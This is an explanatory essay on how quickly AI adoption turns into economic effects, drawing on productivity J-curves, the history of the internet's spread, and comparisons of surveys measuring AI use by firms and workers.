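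Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. At the start of year 1, it gives all of them an AI tool. For two years, five workers stop producing goods and reorganise how the firm works. In year 3 they return to production, and the new methods make everyone 8% more productive. For simplicity, assume the tool is free and doesn't affect productivity until the methods change.

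| Year | Workers producing goods | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Output if reorganising counts as production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | $9.5m | $10.0m |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | $9.5m | $10.0m |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $10.8m | $10.8m |

Recorded output falls by 5%, stays there for a year and then jumps by almost 14%. On a chart, the dip and larger rise look roughly like a J. If the five workers' effort counts as something the firm produced, there is no dip, and the rise in year 3 is 8%. The official figures therefore understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later. Even 8% overstates the productivity gain, because some of it is a return on the $1m of effort the firm put in.

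The firm makes up its lost output a quarter of the way through year 4. A survey would have counted it as an AI user from year 1, and anyone who compared it in year 2 with a similar firm that didn't use AI would have concluded that AI lowers output.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied their model to American data on computers. Counting the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. They inferred the size of that investment largely from firms' stock market values, so the estimate would be too high if investors were too optimistic. In the 2018 working paper, they found that the effects tied to AI were still small but growing.

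There is some evidence of a J-curve in firms that use AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that early users of industrial AI had short-run disruption, after which most improved. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), summarising the research, attributes manufacturers' trouble to new tools that did not fit their existing practices. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a similar pattern in profit margins between 2016 and 2025, but only outside the technology industry. Most firms also book AI spending as a running cost, which lowers profit at once, whereas they would spread the cost of a new building over years. The firms that adopt most may also have expected to gain most, so the later rise may not be due entirely to AI.

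A dip is weak evidence that a rise is coming, because the first two years would have looked the same if the five workers in the example had designed a useless system.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to the whole path from a laboratory result to a changed society. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they forecast that this will take decades because every stage has a speed limit. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and the things that slow it down.

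| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas, and AI must learn from real use |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | Unreliability, and the work of fitting AI to a particular task |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
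| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

The need for real-world experience limits how fast AI methods improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that AlphaZero, a chess program, surpassed every human player within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by trial and error, but they had to do it on roads, which took more than two decades.

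At the product stage, one obstacle is that AI may be able to do a task but not do it reliably. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time, and even at 99% a step it will fail nearly one time in five. Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Cost is another obstacle. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* describes a model of computer vision (AI that interprets images) in which firms quickly automate the tasks where doing so is already profitable. Progress then slows until costs fall a lot or someone finds a new business model.

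Safety concerns slow early adoption most in places like hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that knew this would reasonably want long trials of the next tool.

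Adaptation often depends on many people agreeing to change together, which makes it the least predictable stage. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not updating it are obvious. Jobs can also be slow to change because each is a bundle of tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, since AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections that the profession will grow for decades, and he doubts this is because radiologists have some ability that AI lacks.

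The central claim in this account is that many bottlenecks are outside the AI, so a better AI will not remove them. Suppose an insurer takes 20 working days to settle a claim, and its staff spend two of those days writing. The other 18 are spent waiting for documents, inspections and approvals. An AI that writes instantly cuts the total to 18 days, and a much more capable one would still leave those 18. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find this pattern, because earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts of most work. They argue that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, would face the same external limits.

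Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", still expect AI to affect work at least as much as most economists do. They also warn that its social effects will be hard to foresee, as those of cars and social media were. Most observers, for example, were surprised that people treat chatbots as companions. Because some readers took "normal" to mean minor, Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

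Their account is also partly advice. They write that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be) external", so some of the delay exists because people choose it. Governments can relax rules and companies can ignore them. The Second Thoughts review raises the possibility that nimble startups or lightly regulated countries would push ahead, as Uber did with taxi laws, and outcompete everyone more careful. Forecasters of rapid change make the same argument.

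### Whether the lags are getting shorter

History gives some reason to expect AI to move faster than electricity did. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

These lags run from invention to adoption, though, while this section is about the delay between adoption and effect. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. So getting a technology earlier doesn't necessarily mean using it heavily any earlier.

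Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even adoption is clearly faster for AI than for earlier technologies. By one count, 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost far more to buy than a chatbot does to try, and that the 40% used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think AI may have spread more slowly than computers when measured by hours of use.

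Software may not bring gains sooner than motors did, even though a firm can install it without knocking down walls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a stronger J-curve effect for software than for computer hardware, which suggests that the costly part was changing how people worked. A firm that saves on equipment may still have to pay for retraining and reorganising.

Unlike earlier software, AI may do some of this work itself. Second Thoughts predicts that believers in rapid change will argue that AI could rewrite a company's procedures and train the staff, or simply adapt to the job as it stands. In the worked example, an AI that replaced the five reorganising workers would eliminate the dip. But it would not speed up a regulator's approval, and staff would still need time to trust and learn the new methods.

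Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers directly, to help them use AI. Detroit Edison did much the same in 1905, when it lent motors to manufacturers and provided engineering for free. The comparison suggests that customers of both companies needed help with the work surrounding the new technology. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because AI agents have improved a great deal since 2025. According to a passage added later to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that their adoption in production was still slow.

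Comparing new firms with established ones could help show why AI's effects arrive later than its use. If old habits and equipment cause most of the delay, firms that start with AI should show large gains years before established ones, as factories designed around unit drive (a separate electric motor for each machine) could. If outside constraints such as licences and courts cause it, new firms should be nearly as slow as old ones. If established firms soon gain as much as new ones, AI is probably reorganising their work.

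Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They expect their claims about outside barriers to be tested much more severely once agents reach those thresholds, and they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

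## What the spread of the internet shows

The internet is a good test of the argument because most of the outcome is known. Pollsters began counting users when going online was still a hobby. In the 1990s, some well-known people confidently predicted that the internet would change everything and others that it would come to very little, and those predictions can now be checked.

### Who went online, and when

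In a 1983 Louis Harris & Associates poll, about 1.4% of American adults said they had a home computer and used it to send information over a telephone line. According to Pew Research Center, 14% of adults had internet access in 1995, and 42% had never heard of the internet. Access then mostly meant email and chat over a slow telephone connection. Only 3% of Americans had ever signed on to the Web, the linked pages that most people now think of as the internet (Pew, quoted in Inverse, 2015). Pew's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) reports that 52% of adults used the internet in 2000, 76% in 2010 and 97% in 2026.

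Internet use grew by 38 percentage points between 1995 and 2000, from 14% to 52%. The next 38 points took nineteen years, so use did not reach 90% until 2019. A symmetrical S-curve drawn through the 1995 and 2000 figures and levelling off at 100% would have passed 90% in about 2006. The comparison is rough because the 1995 question was about access and the 2000 question was about use, but no reasonable correction would account for the thirteen-year difference.

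The people who came online late tended to be older, poorer or less educated. In 2000, 70% of Americans under 30 were online, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. The older group did not pass 70% until 2019. Some of that rise came from ageing, as people who were already online turned 65. Some of the later rise, from 75% in 2021 to 88% in 2023, may come from Pew's switch in that period from telephone interviews to web and postal questionnaires. In 2000, 34% of adults in households earning under $30,000 used the internet, compared with 81% in those earning $75,000 or more. The figure was 19% for adults who had not finished high school and 78% for college graduates.

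The type of connection people used also changed. Only 1% of adults had broadband at home in March 2000, and the share didn't reach half until 2007. It has stayed just under 80% since 2023, although nearly everyone is online, because some people use only a phone. Internet users also went online more often. On a typical day in 2000, 29% of adults went online, a little over half of all internet users. By 2014, 71% did, about four fifths of users.

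For the rest of the world, the usual source is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Giles, a journalist at Sherwood News, puts the share of people online at 2% in 1997 and 53% in 2019. Digital TV Europe's *Internet penetration up sevenfold since 2000, says ITU* (2015) gives 6.5% for 2000 and 43% for 2015. By these figures, half the world was online about nineteen years after half of American adults were, although the world figures include children.

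About 76% of people were online in 2026, according to ITU (2026), but the figure was 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The average low-income country is therefore about where the United States was in the late 1990s. Lack of a signal explains only a small part of why people are offline. Some 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so more than a fifth of humanity has coverage but is not online. Price is one obstacle, as a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the typical country but 6.1% in the least developed ones. People who do connect also use less data in low-income countries, where a mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, compared with 20 in high-income countries.

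### Shops, newspapers and travel agents

The internet's effects did not move in step with the number of users or with one another. The table shows two of these effects alongside the adoption figures. The newspaper column uses industry estimates that are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | US adults online | World online | Online share of US retail sales | US newspaper advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
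| 2000 | 52% | 6.5% | 0.9% | $49bn |
| 2005 | 68% | 16% | about 2.5% | $49bn |
| 2010 | 76% | 30% | about 4.5% | $26bn |
| 2015 | 86% | 43% | about 7% | about $20bn |
| 2026 | 97% | 76% | 17% | about $10bn (2022) |

Retail moved online slowly and fairly steadily. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), which uses Census Bureau figures, puts the online share at 0.8% in the first quarter of 2000, when about half of American adults were already internet users, and at 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) puts online sales in that later quarter at $340.2 billion. By the third quarter the share was nearly 18%, and PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that online sales made up almost a third of the growth in retail. The one sudden jump came in the spring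 of 2020, when the pandemic closed shops and the online share rose from about 12% to about 16% in a single quarter. Part of that gain reversed when the shops reopened.

These figures for online sales include orders placed online but paid for in the shop. But total retail sales include cars and petrol, which people rarely buy online, so the online share for things like books and clothes is far higher than 17%.

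Newspapers' advertising income was the same in 2005 as in 2000, although another 16% of adults had come online in between. Job advertisements had already started to move to websites, but a housing boom hid the loss by bringing in more property advertisements. Total advertising income then almost halved in five years. The recession of 2008 and 2009 explains some of the fall, but the income never recovered. Income from classified advertising fell from nearly $20 billion in 2000 to less than $6 billion in 2010.

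Travel agents felt the effect early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 of them in 2000 and roughly 65,000 by the mid-2010s. An airline seat was already an entry in a computer system, and the agent's main advantage was a terminal connected to it. Expedia and Travelocity gave customers the same access in 1996, without anyone having to build a warehouse or deliver anything. But the web was not the only cause. Delta Air Lines capped the commission it paid agents in February 1995, when few Americans had internet access, and abolished its standard commission in 2002. The airlines would probably have cut commissions anyway, though being able to sell directly made it much easier.

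Even within one country, the internet had changed some industries much more than others by 2005. It had transformed travel agencies but not newspapers' finances, and it had hardly changed furniture shops.

### Marking the predictions

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used computer networks for two decades, dismissed most of the claims made about their promise in a February 1995 *Newsweek* essay. He scoffed at the idea of buying books and newspapers over the internet, and said his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would slow drastically, arguing that most people have nothing to say to each other. He thought it would be clear by about 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

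On the other side, Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, forecast a billion internet users by 2000. "The Long Boom", a 1997 *Wired* article by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, described 25 years of prosperity ahead, in which the world economy could double every twelve years. Such optimism was typical of the "new economy", the belief that computers and networks had lifted the old limits on growth.

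| Prediction | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stoll: people won't buy books online | Amazon opened five months later | Wrong at once |
| Stoll: no online database will replace the daily newspaper | Advertising held up for ten years, then almost halved in five | Wrong, but only after 2005 |
| Stoll: online shopping won't make stores obsolete | About 83% of retail sales were still offline in 2026 | Right, though online sales grew far larger than he implied |
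| Krugman: growth will slow drastically | US growth more than halved after 2000, while the share of the world online more than doubled by 2005 | Right about one country |
| Krugman: no bigger than the fax by 2005 | Travel agents had lost ground, but retail and newspapers had changed little | Arguable in 2005, wrong by 2010 |
| Negroponte: a billion users by 2000 | About 400 million in 2000 and a billion in about 2005 | Right, five years late |
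| "The Long Boom": the world economy could double every twelve years | It has grown by 3% to 4% a year, so doubling takes about twenty | Wrong on size |

Stoll described the internet of 1995 mostly accurately, but he assumed it would always lack what it lacked then. He complained that it had no trustworthy way to send money, no salespeople, and nobody to sort good information from bad. He had to pick through many files to find the date of the Battle of Trafalgar. Within four years, encryption protected card payments and Google was helping people find information. Customer reviews have since taken over part of the salesperson's job. These were complementary changes, like the redesigned lathes and factory floors that electric motors needed, and companies supplied them because so many people stood to gain. In 2010 Stoll called the essay a howler, but his view of education has held up better,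 since schools still rely on teachers, and his complaint about unedited information has aged fairly well.

Krugman's predictions are harder to judge. Growth in internet use did slow in the United States, but that was because most young and well-off people were already online, and they had plenty to say to each other. His comparison with the fax machine can't be tested exactly, because nobody has a good measure of the fax's effect on the economy. American output per hour grew at close to 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, about double the earlier rate, which seems to count against him. However, the McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six industries accounted for nearly all of the initial speed-up. They included computer making and retail, where much of the gain came from Walmart and competitors who copied its logistics. A statistician could still reasonably have defended Krugman's claim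 in 2005. Krugman later said that he had been trying to be provocative and was wrong.

The enthusiasts were generally right about the direction of change, but they overestimated its pace, and other people lost a lot of money as a result. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That had been roughly true briefly in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that by 1998 traffic was doubling about once a year. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic about 25,000 times, while doubling every year multiplies it 16 times. Telecoms companies laid cable for growth much closer to the faster rate, and several went bankrupt when the traffic didn't come. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015.

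Choosing the wrong sector could be as expensive as getting the date wrong. Webvan, an online grocer, went public in 1999 and went bankrupt in 2001. It built large automated warehouses before enough customers wanted groceries delivered, and Americans didn't buy groceries online on a large scale until the pandemic. Amazon started with books, which are cheap to post, don't spoil and come in more titles than any shop can stock.

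A prediction in 1999 that the internet would transform shopping looked right that year, foolish in 2002 and right again by 2015. Because it gave no date or sector, it was almost impossible to refute, but also useless to anyone deciding whether to invest in the online grocer Webvan.

### Is AI spreading faster than the internet did?

This evidence supports the premise that the internet spread unevenly and had its effects at different times, but it doesn't establish that AI will do the same. One way to check is to compare the two technologies at the same age. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) does this for the share of American workers who use each one in their jobs. The generative AI figures come from a quarterly survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, and the other figures come from government surveys.

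Esposito and Zhang measure how long each technology has been spreading from its "first usable product". For personal computers this is 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale, and for the internet it is 1995, when it opened to commerce. For generative AI they chose February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator. They also mark a later "mass standard" for personal computers (the IBM PC in 1981) and generative AI (ChatGPT in November 2022).

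| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 25% in 1984 | 7 | 3 |
| Personal computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 16% in 1997 | 2 | – |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 | – |
| Internet | 42% in 2003 | 8 | – |
| Generative AI | 33% in mid-2024 | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI | 45% in mid-2026 | 7 | 3½ |

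At seven years old, generative AI had spread about as far as the internet had at that age, a level the computer took sixteen years to reach. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's spread at work has been fast but has precedents.

That conclusion depends heavily on using GPT-2 as the starting point for AI. Hardly anybody outside research used GPT-2, and OpenAI at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. Office workers in 1995 could buy internet access from companies that advertised on television, but in 2019 they had no comparable way to use GPT-2 on the job. ChatGPT is much closer to an equivalent of the commercial internet. Counting from its release, AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years, while the internet had reached only about 20% after the same time. If GPT-2 remains the starting point, the internet should also be counted from a stage when mainly researchers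 used it. Tim Berners-Lee made the Web public in 1991, ten years before the internet reached 42% of workers. AI spread faster in both comparisons.

Comparing how many percentage points each technology gained per year avoids having to choose a start date for each. Internet use at work rose 26 points between 1997 and 2001, or about 6.5 a year. Computer use rose 21 points between 1984 and 1993, or 2.3 a year. Generative AI use rose 12 points in the two years to mid-2026, or about 6 a year. By this measure, AI has been spreading at about the internet's pace, and its lead comes from its first two years, when it reached a third of workers.

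This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, against reading too much into fast product launches. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram or Facebook. They reply that social networks are of little use until a person's friends have joined, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user. Many early users were also trying out something they had heard about, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million. The warning is sound, though by 2026 the survey figures had climbed well past what curiosity alone could explain.

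All of these percentages measure breadth, so they can't reveal whether AI's users rely on it as much as internet users did in 2001.

### Is AI spreading more evenly?

The internet reached graduates long before it reached people who had left school early. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, tested whether the same is happening with AI. Comparing two technologies in the same year, or the same number of years after their introduction, confuses how widely they have spread with how unequally, so Watanabe compared them at the same level of use. For each country, Watanabe took the share of people aged 16 to 74 who had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025, then looked for the year in which about the same share had used the internet, to within five percentage points.

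In Spain, 37.9% had used generative AI in 2025, and 36.6% had used the internet in 2003. The gap in use between Spaniards with higher education and those with the least schooling was about 30 points for AI in 2025 (51% against 20%) and 56 points for the internet in 2003 (71% against 15%).

In the 16 of 35 countries with a matching year, the median gap in use between well-educated people and the least educated was 28.6 points for AI, about half the internet's 56.4. The gap was smaller for AI in every country except North Macedonia, where the two gaps were practically the same. The difference between AI and the internet was smaller as a ratio, with well-educated people about 2.8 times as likely as the least educated to use AI and 3.9 times as likely to use the internet.

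The halving probably exaggerates the change, mainly because Europe has many more graduates than it had twenty years ago. In 2003 so few Spaniards had degrees that internet use could reach 37% of the country only if a large majority of graduates were online. By 2025 AI could reach the same level with only half of graduates using it, which leaves less room for a gap. Watanabe tried two other ways of matching that account for this better. With these, the gap was still smaller for AI than for the internet, but the difference fell to about 10 or 11 points, and only seven or eight countries had a match.

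Students also complicate the result because the survey classes people by the education they have completed. A 17-year-old at school counts as poorly educated, and about 85% of students use generative AI. In Latvia the least-educated group used AI more than the population as a whole. But a similar share of students, about 86%, used the internet in the matching years. When Watanabe looked only at people aged 25 to 54, most of whom have left education, the education gap in percentage points was still smaller for AI than for the internet in all twelve countries with a match.

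The choice of countries is a more serious limit. The Netherlands, Sweden, Germany and France dropped out because their internet use was already too high when the data began, so the sixteen countries left are mostly ones where the internet came late. The ratio result also weakens when Watanabe removes five countries whose match was the first year on record. He acknowledges that he expected a smaller gap before he did the analysis, and he never made his plan public, so nobody can check whether he wrote it beforehand. He also used internet banking to test whether later technologies have smaller gaps. Its gap was no smaller than the internet's, and as a ratio it was larger in 12 of 15 countries. One comparison can't settle the question, but it suggests that AI's gap isn't smaller just because AI came later.

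Watanabe's figures also measure only breadth, and the gap in how much and how well people use AI could be wider.

### Where AI differs from the internet

To go online in 1995, a household needed a modem, a telephone line, a subscription and a computer, which for many families cost at least a month's wages. By 2022 nearly every American adult already had everything needed to use a chatbot. This is probably the main reason generative AI spread so fast in its first two years, and a likely reason its use varies less by education than early internet use did.

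The same dependence limits AI in poorer countries. People who are not online can't use a chatbot, so consumer AI can reach no more people than the internet does, which is 76% of the world and 32% of people in low-income countries. If AI spreads as far and as fast as it can, its use across countries in the next few years will look much like internet use today.

Dial-up users had a waiting period that AI users have not had. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people heard about the internet, hesitated over the price of a computer, and got some practice at work or at a friend's house before buying one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the absence of this waiting period has sped up the spread of AI only slightly.

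Much of the practice that internet users got while waiting came before any survey counted them as users, whereas AI users learn after they appear in the statistics. At the same adoption percentage, the AI population therefore probably contains more beginners, and their work is likely to take longer to change much.

The internet improved because companies laid cable, put up phone masts and built websites, and the seven years broadband took to reach half of American adults reflect the pace of that work. The network helped engineers cooperate, but people still did the engineering. AI can do some of the work of improving AI, so the internet's history can't put a limit on how fast AI's abilities will grow. It is a better guide to how long shops, newspapers and households take to change their habits, though that assumes people are the ones making the changes.

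### A comparison chosen after the fact

A sceptic could object that people compare AI with the internet only because the internet succeeded. In 1995 the internet was one of several technologies expected to transform the home. Another was interactive television, which nobody now compares with AI. Time Warner had just launched an interactive network in Orlando, Florida, that let viewers order films and shop through their televisions. It reached about 4,000 homes, and the company shut it down in 1997.

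The objection is correct that the internet's success is no evidence that AI will succeed. But in the reply about uneven spread, the comparison serves only to judge how long change takes if a technology turns out to matter, and successful technologies are the right cases for that. Choosing a successful technology should, if anything, make change look faster than it usually is, and the internet still took decades.

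A bigger problem is that people can choose whichever successful technology supports their view of AI. The computer, which took sixteen years to reach just under half of workers, and electricity, which took longer, suggest gradual adoption, while the smartphone suggests sudden adoption. According to Pew Research Center, 58% of American adults had a smartphone in 2014, less than seven years after the first iPhone, and many of them were replacing a mobile phone they already carried. The smartphone resembles AI more than the internet does in that it also spread to people who already had most of what they needed. Even so, people could buy a smartphone in an afternoon, but Uber, mobile banking and the arguments about children and screens took years to appear.

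## How widely and how deeply AI is used

Published figures for AI use by businesses in 2026 range from about a quarter of firms to more than two thirds. The figure for the share of working hours spent using AI is about 5%. Most of the researchers worked carefully, and their results differ mainly because they counted different things.

In a hypothetical economy, ten firms have 100 workers each, and everyone works 40 hours a week. Six firms don't use AI. In three others, 20 workers per firm use it for 2 hours a week each, and in the last one, 80 workers use it for 10 hours a week each. A survey of firms would put adoption at 40%, since four of the ten use AI. A survey of workers would put it at 14%, since 140 of the 1,000 use it. These workers use AI for 920 of the 40,000 hours worked each week, or 2.3%.

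The three measures can also move separately, as the table shows.

| | Share of firms | Share of workers | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 14% | 2.3% |
| One worker in each of the six other firms tries AI for an hour a week | 100% | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| The heavy-using firm's 80 users go from 10 hours a week to 20 | 40% | 14% | 4.3% |

The share of firms using AI can make AI use look widespread across the economy when only six people use it for an hour a week. It can also stay the same while AI's share of working time nearly doubles.

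### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million, so it contacts each business once every twelve weeks, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. About 20,000 businesses answered each round at the end of 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note that compares the main American surveys. Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to hospitals, tabulates the results of each round in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

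*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks helped with the survey, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta ran the American part.

Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and expense software, measures AI adoption by searching its customers' spending for payments to AI companies rather than by surveying businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the results, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarises them.

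| Source | Period | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all firms | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Any use in a business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Census Bureau, firms with 250 or more staff | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | The same | 41% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | A payment to an AI company by a Ramp customer | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | An executive's answer that the firm uses AI | 69% |
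| Atlanta Fed, United States only | November 2025 | An executive's answer, weighted by number of staff | 78% |

The gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives' is even wider than it looks, because the Bureau's was only about 18% when the executives answered.

Firm size explains part of the gap between the Bureau's estimate and the Atlanta Fed's. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and the Bureau counts a three-person plumbing business the same as a supermarket chain. Firms with 250 or more staff make up under 1% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. The Atlanta Fed drew only 38% of its responses from firms with fewer than 50 staff, although these make up 95% of firms, and it weighted the answers by number of staff. Its 78% is therefore the share of workers whose employer uses AI in some way, whether or not they use it themselves.

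Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting are probably the biggest cause of the gap, but work by Census Bureau economists and their colleagues suggests there are other causes too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Bureau's survey answers by number of employees, which raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%. That is still less than half of what the executives reported for the same winter.

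The Bureau's questions probably account for much of the rest. They cover only the last two weeks, so a firm that last used a chatbot a month ago should answer no. The term "AI" is also vague. When the Atlanta Fed asked specifically about the large language models behind chatbots, its figure dropped from 78% to 54%, so many executives must have been counting other kinds of software. About one in ten people who answer the Census survey for their business don't know whether it uses AI, and the Bureau keeps them in the total. In health care in early autumn 2026, for example, 27.6% said yes and 63.0% said no, so the share using AI was about 30% among those who gave a definite answer.

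Executives may also exaggerate their use of AI. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using it to make their firms more efficient. A few years ago, when companies worried more about staff pasting secrets into chatbots, leaders may have felt pressure to underreport it. Nobody has measured the size of this bias.

The FRED Blog post describes the Ramp figure as the share of "all businesses", but the data cover only businesses that use Ramp. Firms that pay their bills through a young software company may well be keener than average on other new software. The data also leave out free chatbots and AI features built into programs that a firm already pays for, so the figure probably misses some AI users among Ramp's own customers. It also counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm whose customer service department runs on AI.

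Firms and their workers also do not always adopt AI together. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some workers had evidently started on their own, while some firms had put AI into their systems without giving staff a tool to use. In 65% of the firms whose workers used AI, they used it for three tasks or fewer.

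### When the question changes

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. By that count, 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the figure immediately rose to about 17%.

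The effect varied widely by industry. In manufacturing, the new question raised reported use by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling the old figure. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it raised reported use by 10.6 points, a relative increase of less than 50%. A furniture maker that used AI to write advertisements but not to make furniture could truthfully have answered no to the old question in October and yes to the new one in November. Writing is part of the service a consultant provides, so the old question already covered a consultant's use of AI for writing.

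Because of the break, the two sets of figures can't be joined into one curve. A chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large firms giving up AI uses only figures collected under the old wording. Under the new wording, AI use among the largest firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

The Bureau changed the question again in the round that began on 19 October 2026, after an executive order on terminology. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives a longer list of examples. Willison found the new wording absurd but hoped the explanation would keep businesses from getting confused, and so far it seems to have done so. Use was 24.6% in the last round before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. It had been rising by about 0.3 points a round, so the new wording could have lowered the reported figures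 slightly, but there was no jump like the one in 2025.

### Workers and their tasks

Surveys of workers avoid the problem of firm size, but they have to decide how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In February 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 American employees how often they used AI in their jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reported that half did. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports that this half includes people who use it only a few times a year. 28% of employees used it at least a few times a week, and only 13% used it every day.

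The Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming run quarterly with about 5,000 working-age Americans, found in November 2025 that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs and 12% had used it daily in the previous week. The two surveys differ by nine points on how many workers use AI at all and by one point on how many use it daily. Some of the difference may be growth, since the surveys were three months apart. But it also makes sense that surveys agree better about heavy users, because occasional users may not remember using a chatbot months ago.

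Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured generative AI use task by task. They asked people their occupation, then showed them that occupation's ten most important tasks from O*NET, a government database of what each occupation involves. People ticked the tasks they did and then the ones they regularly used generative AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

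AI use has been described as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, and for more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do them use it. But the share of workers using AI exceeds 70% in only 16% of occupations. No task exceeds 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks exceed 50%. In the occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

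People in this survey earn a small reward for filling in forms online, so they are probably more at ease with computers than the average worker. But the survey's figures on hours, earnings and working from home match official surveys, and its figure for ChatGPT use matches a survey that reached people by post, including some with no internet access. These matches make its estimate of how many people use AI more credible, but it is harder to check whether people accurately report which tasks they use AI for.

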